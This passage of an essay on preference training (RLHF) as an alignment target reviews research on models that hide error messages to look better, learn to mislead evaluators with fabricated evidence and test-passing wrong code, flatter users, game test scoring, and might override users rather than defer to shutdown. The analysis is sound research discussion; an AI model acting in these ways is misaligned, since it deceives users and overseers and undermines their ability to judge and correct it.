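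The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they describe these as partly moral choices. They recommend stricter requirements for systems that have more influence, so a chatbot that remembers a user for years would need more safeguards than a program used once.

None of the scores in the reading example reflect whether the person asked to change. Suppose the thriller reader has always wanted to enjoy demanding novels, and acquiring the taste is worth 55 points to them. The initial self then values the change at 64 and local habits at 60, so even a system that serves only the initial self should help the reader change. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in preference directly, which would allow them to include such wishes.

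A request made in advance does not settle every case. The man who wanted to be a poet had asked for a life that made him miserable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can refuse, following the preference she had when she thought about her health, or order the food, respecting the decision she is making now. Alice's rating would favour whatever she wanted when she gave it.

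## Evaluators whose judgment is shaped by the system

Even if a system doesn't change what people want, it can affect how well they judge its work. A user who wants a working program may approve a broken one because the system hid an error message or defended its code persuasively. In the terms of social epistemology, a rating can be treated as testimony. The rater vouches for an answer, and the developer, who can't check every answer, takes the rater's word for it. This testimony is evidence of quality only if raters can tell good answers from bad ones independently of the system they are judging.

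Bayes' rule gives the value of a rating:

odds that an approved answer is correct = odds beforehand × (share of correct answers that raters approve / share of wrong answers that raters approve)

Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Approval then doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. If raters approved 80% of wrong answers too, their approval would carry no information about correctness.

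### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who use a chatbot that searches the web usually don't see the pages it reads, but they can still rate its answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from such ratings. In the paper's model, the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what the system did. The rater then prefers the observation for which, under that belief, they expect the events to be better on average. Training therefore rewards a system for how good its actions look to the rater.

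In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. The installation succeeds half the time. A success scores 6 points, a visible failure scores −5, and a failure with the error message suppressed scores −7, because the user can't see what went wrong. The log is empty both when a failure is hidden and when the assistant makes no attempt. A trusting rater who sees an empty log thinks there is only a 10% chance that it hides a failure, and so scores it −0.7.

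| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −0.5 | 2.65 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.7 |

Training on this rater's choices favours hiding errors, which is worse for the user than doing nothing. Showing errors would score higher only if the rater thought an empty log had more than a 71% chance of hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for this behaviour, in which the system looks better by increasing how much the rater overestimates its performance.

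Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure. The best policy is not to try, but that leaves an empty log, which the rater values at −6.3. Trying and showing the errors has a true value of −3.9, and the rater values it correctly, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a system gives up true value so that the rater will underestimate it less.

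They prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong, if the same events always produce the same observation. Take a policy that is best in fact but does not look best, and another that looks best but is not. Compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

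The policy that looks best to evaluators has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so evaluators must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues show that the result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

A developer could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the reward model in four simulated cases. This produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF produced it in none. The correction can fail because ratings don't always reveal how the rater values each outcome. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the ratings can't show how the rater values each of those two outcomes. The developer also has to know what raters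 believe about events they did not see, and these beliefs may differ between raters.

### Answers that become more convincing but no more correct

Raters can also misjudge work they can see in full. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes this more likely, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

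The researchers trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

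They then recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes for each answer, the programmers had ten minutes for each program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
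|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

After training, the models made up more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. An evaluator approved one such program even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true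 correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model could reveal the damage done by over-optimisation. Here, human approval rose with the reward, so another round of ratings under the same conditions would have suggested an improvement. Developers who check a few answers themselves could also mistake the change for an improvement.

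The time limits probably made the evaluators rely more on the model's arguments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read carefully in three minutes. Commercial raters may also work quickly, but Wen and colleagues did not test how the effect changes with more time or greater expertise. Both models are also old and small by current standards.

### Users who become surer that they are right

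The evaluators in that experiment were judging other people's questions. Users who ask for personal advice have a stake in the answer, and a chatbot that takes their side may change how they see the matter. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take users' side and how this affects people.

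Researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts chosen because other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human baseline for these posts was therefore 0%. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing actions such as lying or forging a signature.

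Three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, then measured the effects. In two of them, people imagined being in a dilemma where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with one of two versions of an AI model, over eight rounds. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising:

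| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, sycophantic reply compared with critical one | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live-chat differences were about 1 point and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects. People who thought an AI reply came from another person rated it more highly, but it did not influence their judgment any more strongly.

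Participants also rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the first imagined dilemma, they trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward replies that made people surer of themselves, and the raters would believe they had consulted an independent adviser. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happened.

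In a letter to *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison, arguing that highly rated online comments may not represent how people talk to one another, since people flatter each other too (quoted in the Simanaitis Says blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often expect the same neutrality from AI. Meng's objection affects the estimate of how unusual the models' behaviour is, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply.

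The experiments have other limits. They had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic. In the live chat, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have become surer of something true. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, immediately after a brief exposure, and all the participants lived in the United States.

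*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examines longer use. In one of its five studies, participants talked to an assigned AI every other day for three weeks. Sycophantic AI had a lasting effect on how users felt about talking to other people, but this does not show whether users became worse at judging the AI.

### Persuasion that does not depend on accuracy

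Sycophantic replies strengthen opinions that people already have. Current models can also change people's opinions, and do so better than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3 points.

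In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. In a typical conversation it made about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

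A rating of how informative a conversation was would therefore have been poor evidence of its accuracy. However, the researchers instructed these systems to persuade and did not train them on participants' ratings, so the experiments don't show that preference training teaches a model to persuade with false claims.

AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change opinions for good. The finding is less reassuring about ratings, which developers usually collect straight after a response, when the effect is strongest.

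### Raters who learn from the same models

When millions of people use the same few models, their judgments may become more alike, and the next models then learn from those judgments. Agreement among a majority of raters is strong evidence only if they judge independently, as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues propose that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements, and the AI reports a combination of everyone's beliefs. People then combine this report with their own measurements. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

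Whether the group finds the truth depends on one product:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, but the probability of reaching it is zero if the product is above 1. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1.

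The product is also the factor by which old confidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in each direction, the factor is 4, so ten round trips multiply the original confidence by about a million. New measurements add only a fixed amount each time. Errors in the early measurements therefore eventually outweigh all the later evidence.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that giving each user a personal model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula makes this less likely than it sounds, because for an echo chamber to form with a single user, the two trust levels must multiply to more than 1, so either the user or the AI has to trust the other's belief more than its own. More generally, their mathematical model leaves out several things that could break the loop. Users can check facts, and AI systems can learn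 from sources other than users' beliefs, such as running code. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less when it represents more people.

They then simulated the loop using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy started with an opinion from a Reddit debate and revised it after consulting an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all the opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies shared their training, were told how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence, so the result may be a poor guide to how people would behave.

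### What studies of the loop have measured

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. They sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts and measured diversity by how widely the ideas were spread across it. They focused on morality, politics and religion, where diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

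The stronger evidence comes from three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. The researchers describe the evidence as early-stage. Versions also differ in many other ways, so a change on the date of an update can't show that the new version had learned from users' altered opinions.

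Other studies have measured parts of the loop separately. The experiments on advice and persuasion show that one conversation can change a person's judgment. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work in which interaction with AI amplified small biases in people's judgments. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that using AI made people's ideas slightly more alike. The effect depends on how people use AI. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), changing the prompt but not the model made students' essays more varied instead of more similar.

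Some developers train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) states that researchers have yet to study the closed loop, in which AI makes people's work more uniform and those people then supply the data for the next models. It is still a conjecture that a population would lock in a false belief this way, though a mathematical model and a simulation support it.

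### Restoring independent judgment

Defenders of preference training can reply that developers should give raters better help. Wen and colleagues list several forms of assistance: splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a second model criticise the answer, and having two models debate it in front of a judge. Debate should make a dishonest argument harder to win, because the opponent has a reason to expose its flaws. Khan and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, state in their title that debating with more persuasive models "leads to more truthful answers". But Wen and colleagues warn that most studies of assistance had not tested it on the kind of subtle errors that RLHF produced in their experiment.

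How much a critic helps raters depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system. In the earlier example, raters approved 80% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so approval multiplied the odds of correctness by 1.2. Suppose a critic leads them to reject 60% of the wrong answers they would have approved, and 10% of the correct ones. Approval then multiplies the odds by 2.8. If the critic shares half of the system's blind spots and catches only 30% of those wrong answers, approval multiplies the odds by 1.6. A critic built from the same base model, or trained on the same raters' approval, may well share many of the system's blind spots.

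The persuasion experiments from 2026 give some indirect evidence about debate. Participants could not distinguish true claims from false ones, and a judge with the same weakness might side with whichever debater made more claims. However, participants heard only one side, so nobody challenged false claims. AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers restricted its speed and length, which supports limiting how much each debater can write. This would make the debaters more evenly matched, but it would not make them more truthful.

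Expertise may not be enough to keep raters from being misled. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had Python experience and could run the code, but still approved almost half of the wrong programs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. More time may help more than expertise alone. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments, made with full information, with many cheap ones.

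For personal advice, independence may depend more on who does the rating. Cheng and colleagues could identify sycophancy because they compared the models with people who had no part in the conflict and had not talked to the AI about it. A developer could also ask outsiders, rather than the user, to rate a conversation. But they would know less about the user's life and would hear only the user's side.

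Outsiders can also lose their independence if they learn from similar chatbots how to judge advice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* questions whether a human baseline free of AI influence still exists. For tasks with known answers, developers can test raters' judgment directly by mixing in wrong answers and recording the share that raters approve. If that share rises from one version of a model to the next, part of any gain in approval comes from raters missing more errors.

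## Alternatives to preferences as the target, and defences of keeping them

Critics of preference training have proposed replacing preferences as the target with norms that suit a system's social role, explicit models of what people value, or written principles that another AI system applies. Developers also use rewards that a program can check. Someone or something still has to judge whether the system met each of these targets, so replacing preferences may not remove the problems that come from judging.

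| Target | What it avoids | What can return | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role norms | Following whatever a user comes to want | Biased judgments about whether the system complied | Negotiation among the people affected |
| Models of values | Choices recorded without reasons | Answers that people form during the interview | Long interviews, and little testing so far |
| Written principles | Tired or inconsistent human raters | The AI grader's own biases | Power for whoever writes the principles |
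| Checkable rewards | Raters' biases | Goodhart's law, and omissions from the check | Many tasks have no such check |

### Norms for a system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the right standard for a system depends on its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They think RLHF often works this way already, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. On this reading, the raters' comparisons are evidence about a standard rather than the target of training.

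They suggest that a good assistant would do four things:

- It would not assume that it knows what the user wants.
- It would help with a hard choice by informing the user, without pretending that one option is best.
- It would respect the user's values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and let them change without manipulating them.
- It would respect other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone, or refuse to help.

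An assistant that met this standard would correct the false belief that muscle turns into fat, and ask what the family wanted before writing a eulogy. The standard is less helpful with the reader who could learn to love demanding novels. It allows "normatively acceptable" changes in values, but someone still has to say which ones qualify, as Kanwal and Tran try to do with their limits on influence.

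When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to agree on its norms. This is a form of contractualism, the view that principles get their force from fair agreement. The main theoretical argument for adding up preferences instead is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if the system and every person satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, everyone has the same beliefs, and the system follows any preference everyone shares. A critic who rejects completeness, one of these axioms, can reject the theorem's premises. The theorem also does not determine the weights.

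An agreement can protect interests that adding up everyone's preferences would override. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Pooling their preferences would favour the copying, but an agreement could let copyright holders veto it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to find it easier to agree on a limited set of rules than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Where people cannot agree and a system has little effect on others, each group could run its own system. Otherwise, developers could use the norms that people would hypothetically accept.

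Wang objects that this solution fails because role norms can also conflict incommensurably. Suppose a user asks for help writing a harsh message to a brother who owes them money. The assistant should respect both the user's wishes and the brother's interests. Perhaps neither the harsh version nor a softer one is better, and slightly improving either would still not make it better than the other.

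Wang is right that giving a system a role does not make its values comparable, but an agreement can settle a question that those values leave open. In Coyne's account, people with authority can resolve a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. If users and others agreed that assistants may write harsh messages but not threatening ones, developers would have a reason to follow that rule, even if another rule would have been equally acceptable. This reply works only for actual agreements. If the agreement is hypothetical, nobody has made the decision, and values that leave the question open may also leave open which rule people would have chosen.

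Wang also doubts that developers could, in practice, train systems to predict which choices people find hard. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to think they could. None of the language models in the study expressed indecision at first, but after fine-tuning on 3,960 examples of human decisions, a substantial fraction of their responses did. However, an indecisive answer does not show why a choice is hard, so the result does not fully address Wang's objection.

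Training is the larger difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training assistants to comply with people's judgments about ideal assistance. Raters may be less likely to reward flattery if they are asked which response a good assistant would give rather than which one they like. But they would be no better at noticing a fabricated quotation or a hidden error, and a reward model fitted to their answers could still be over-optimised.

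### Eliciting values and reasons

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. These models are meant to separate values from cravings, fads and slogans without deciding which values people should hold. The best-developed example is in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation can count as a value, but whether it is open is merely an instrumental criterion.

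Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a particular request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to.
2. The chatbot turns each person's answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.
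3. People compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. One value is wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it also balances a competing concern.

The judgments form a network called the moral graph, in which each link leads from one value to another judged wiser in a given context. In the abortion example, a participant who began with a political position might arrive at a card about encouraging the girl to make her own choice, while one who began with religious authority might arrive at a card about helping her find people with more life experience. A single response could encourage her to make her own choice and also help her find such people.

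Klingefjord and colleagues tested the procedure on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these people as experts.

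A card can record information that a comparison loses, and the graph can leave two values unlinked when neither is wiser. Two raters who choose the same answer about a twitching eyelid would produce different cards if one described checking the facts and the other described listening for reassurance. But a rater who doesn't realise that tone influences them would also describe checking the facts, and the interview would not reveal the difference.

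The interview could also create the values it records, because a language model writes the card and the participant approves it. Edelman and colleagues criticise other text-based methods because it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accept, but the same criticism applies to their own example. Participants reported leaving with a better idea of what mattered to them, which could mean they had discovered a value or had just formed one. Researchers could investigate this by interviewing the same people twice, with different chatbots, and comparing the cards.

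The results show that people accepted the process, but not that it produces a better AI system, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training for future work. Their definition requires an alignment target to be something developers can turn into an objective and then optimise. Once developers optimise that objective, its errors and omissions can cause the same harm as those in a reward model. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

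Specifying one value may also shift a model's other values. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) steered several models towards one of four values: hedonism, power, security or stimulation. Some other values moved in the same direction and some in the opposite direction. Strong effects often involved values far apart on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of human values, which is meant to place the most compatible values next to each other. The effects varied between models, so a developer who trained for one value would need to measure the others each time.

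### Written principles and AI graders

Companies can write down how a model should behave and have another model apply the text. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples of such documents. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses the principles to criticise and revise responses and to choose between them. The revisions and choices then become training data.

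A developer can also use a written value to produce example responses. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) did this separately for 66 values, including "non-condescending engagement". For each one, a language model generated conversations from a short specification. The researchers filtered these for quality and adherence to the specification, leaving 5,000 examples for fine-tuning other models. No human rater had to choose between responses, but the result depends on how well the generating model and the filter applied the specification.

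Unlike a set of preference comparisons, written principles can state a priority, for example that accuracy matters more than agreement with the user. If the company publishes them, anyone can read and dispute them without having to infer them from thousands of labels.

The weakness of written principles is that they can be interpreted in different ways. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. Involving the public does not necessarily make principles clearer. Klingefjord and colleagues list statements that participants in one public exercise endorsed, including that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice. A longer document with reasons and worked cases would settle more of these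 questions, but it would still have gaps where its writers had not foreseen a conflict.

Training can also hide conflicts between principles that a written constitution leaves open. Wang points out that in constitutional AI, developers settle these trade-offs during training, when they build a reward model that still produces a single number. A constitution may say only that candour and kindness both matter, but the reward model gives each a definite weight that nobody wrote down.

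Whoever writes the document decides which disagreements it settles. Klingefjord and colleagues observe that fine-tuning teams at large companies currently set alignment targets, and that the companies are uneasy about this role. In Coyne's terms, graders who apply a company's document extend the company's judgment. A company can reasonably set a chatbot's tone this way, but this gives it no special authority over contested moral questions.

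The graders may also reintroduce preferences. A grader trained on human comparisons may have learned to favour confident or agreeable answers, and may continue to do so while citing a principle about accuracy. *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment* describes AI feedback as faster and cheaper than human feedback but warns that it can subtly introduce "non-aligned information". *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) extends its critique of human feedback to AI feedback.

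Outsiders often cannot find out how a grader learned to judge, but with access they could test it. For example, they could instruct it to judge accuracy and give it pairs of equally accurate answers, one of which agrees more warmly with the user. If it reliably chose the warmer answer, it would be applying some standard other than accuracy.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program that compares a mathematics answer with the known solution isn't affected by fatigue or flattery, so checkable rewards remove raters' biases from the tasks they cover. Goodhart's law still applies, because the check may accept wrong answers.

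Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and also 1% of wrong ones. Correct programs and wrong programs that pass get the same reward, so training in its idealised form makes both more common by the same factor. With enough optimisation pressure, only programs that pass remain, and the share of them that are correct is

correct programs / (correct programs + wrong programs that pass)

where both quantities are shares of the base policy's output. The result depends on how hard the task is:

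| Correct programs before training | Wrong programs that pass, before training | Correct programs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% |

Both rows use the same tests. On the easy task, training on them produces a good programmer, and on the hard one it mostly selects programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Training never makes correct programs rarer here, but a developer who looked only at the pass rate would see 100% both times. Wen and colleagues' experiment with two simple tests is a real example of this problem.

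Systems may also act on the scoring process. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that had attacked another company during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored.

A check also covers only what its author thought to include. Tests of whether a program works may not measure whether anyone can read it, and rewarding correct answers does not prevent sycophancy elsewhere. Yang and colleagues measured the largest late increase in sycophancy after a training stage with checkable rewards. If a developer trained only on checkable tasks, responses such as the eulogies would depend on whatever the model had learned from other data.

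### People's authority over their own lives

Since every alternative has its own problems, defenders can argue for keeping preferences. Their strongest moral argument is that adults are entitled to decide how to live. A system that follows people's preferences respects that right, while one that follows a theory of what is good for them may impose someone else's values. Wang adds that the alternatives tend to rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic.

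This is a good argument about decisions, but it doesn't extend to facts. A patient has the authority to refuse an operation, and a doctor has to respect that. But the doctor should not say the operation is unnecessary just because the patient would like to hear it. A sycophantic chatbot satisfies the patient's wish for good news and leaves them less able to use that authority well.

The argument also gives little support to the usual way of collecting preferences. A contractor who judges replies to a stranger's prompt is not making a decision about their own life. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority over how a system treats others. A group of annotators could have some authority if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had committed to following its decisions. He compares this arrangement to a government that sets up an independent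 agency and then does not interfere with it.

Respect for authority is therefore a reason to let users set the tone of their own assistant and to let representative panels decide some public rules. It doesn't justify training one reward model on thousands of contractors' choices and applying it to everyone.

### Deferring under uncertainty

Another defence is that a system can pursue preferences safely if it is uncertain what they are. The computer scientists Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have argued that such a system would have a reason to ask people what they want and to let them switch it off.

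Suppose, for example, that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system first lets the user decide, and the user always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the average is 6. The system therefore defers because that satisfies the user's preferences better.

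The benefit depends on the user's judgment. If the user makes the wrong decision in a share e of cases, deferring is worth

6 − 10e

which falls below 2 once e exceeds 40%. After RLHF, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments made errors in 46% to 59% of cases. A system that expected this many errors would, by its own calculation, do better to act without asking.

A system can also stop deferring as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that an action is good, acting immediately is worth 9.8. Deferring to the user is worth 9.9 if the user is a perfect judge, but only 9.7 if the user is wrong 2% of the time. In the second case, the system would override a user who is usually right. This may be the correct decision if the system's confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where it isn't.

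The calculation assumes that the user has a preference for the system to discover. A user who cannot rank the options may make up an answer when asked, and the system may influence that answer. An ordinary reward model also doesn't represent the uncertainty in its estimates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep the useful part of the idea. They hold that a good assistant is uncertain about what the user wants, but they don't make satisfying those wants its only goal.

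### What people would prefer if better informed

Defenders can answer many objections by changing which preferences count. Philosophers and economists have long suggested using idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with the relevant facts and time to think. For example, a rater comparing answers about blood in the urine who mistook a calm tone for accuracy would choose the correct warning if informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution that works when people change their minds because they have learned something.

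It works less well when preferences change for reasons other than learning. A reader who could either keep a taste for local news or acquire one for gossip might know everything about both lives and still judge them differently before and after the change. Someone might also know everything about a family and still be unable to rank two eulogies.

Edelman and colleagues' objection to cleaning up preference data also applies to idealised preferences, because someone has to decide what counts as full information, and that cannot be worked out from the preferences themselves. Developers also never observe idealised preferences, so the system has to predict them from ordinary behaviour, with no direct way to check the predictions.

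Idealisation also weakens the argument from authority. When Alice asks for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse such requests, a system that follows her predicted, better-informed wishes may overrule what she has just decided. The two defences are most compatible if the system uses its prediction to choose which information to offer and leaves the decision to her. This respects Alice's choice, but the system's advice can still influence what she chooses.

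### Improvement without an agreed ideal

The last defence accepts that preference data contain no theory of the good but treats this as a strength. It draws on a debate in political philosophy. John Rawls held that a theory of justice should begin by describing a perfectly just society. Amartya Sen and other supporters of non-ideal theory think people can compare real options and reduce obvious injustices without first describing one.

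Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that RLHF already works like this. Raters say which of two responses is better or less harmful, testers search for dangerous behaviour, and developers correct failures as they find them. People who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that a chatbot should not help plan a violent attack.

Pattison adds that pursuing an ideal can make things worse. For example, developers might remove race from a hiring program's data because race would be irrelevant to hiring in a perfectly just world. The program could still discriminate through details that stand in for race, such as postcodes, and without the data on race the developers may be unable to detect this. He also argues that the ideal is redundant, because if we judge candidate ideals by how well they realise certain basic values, we can use those values to compare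 the real options directly.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment must wait for a complete moral theory, but it is weaker as a defence of preference training. Removing race from the hiring program can backfire because its developers improve one feature while others get worse. A reward can do the same, whether it came from a philosopher's ideal or from raters' casual choices. Pattison thinks RLHF resists this problem because nobody designs its reward as an account of perfect justice. But the problem can arise without such an account, as it does in the medical answer that explains only the cause and not when to see a doctor.

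In the published version of the argument, Pattison claims that non-ideal methods "produce measurable improvements" by targeting clear harms, but whether they do depends on how improvement is measured. A developer who compared the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments by approval would have recorded progress where there was hardly any.

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update is a better example for Pattison. The company reversed a harmful change within days, without a complete account of what a good assistant is. But its A/B tests had favoured the update, so it needed other evidence to recognise the mistake. Repeated revision works best when developers have several ways to detect harm. A developer can accept Pattison's case for comparison and revision while treating preferences as only one of those ways.
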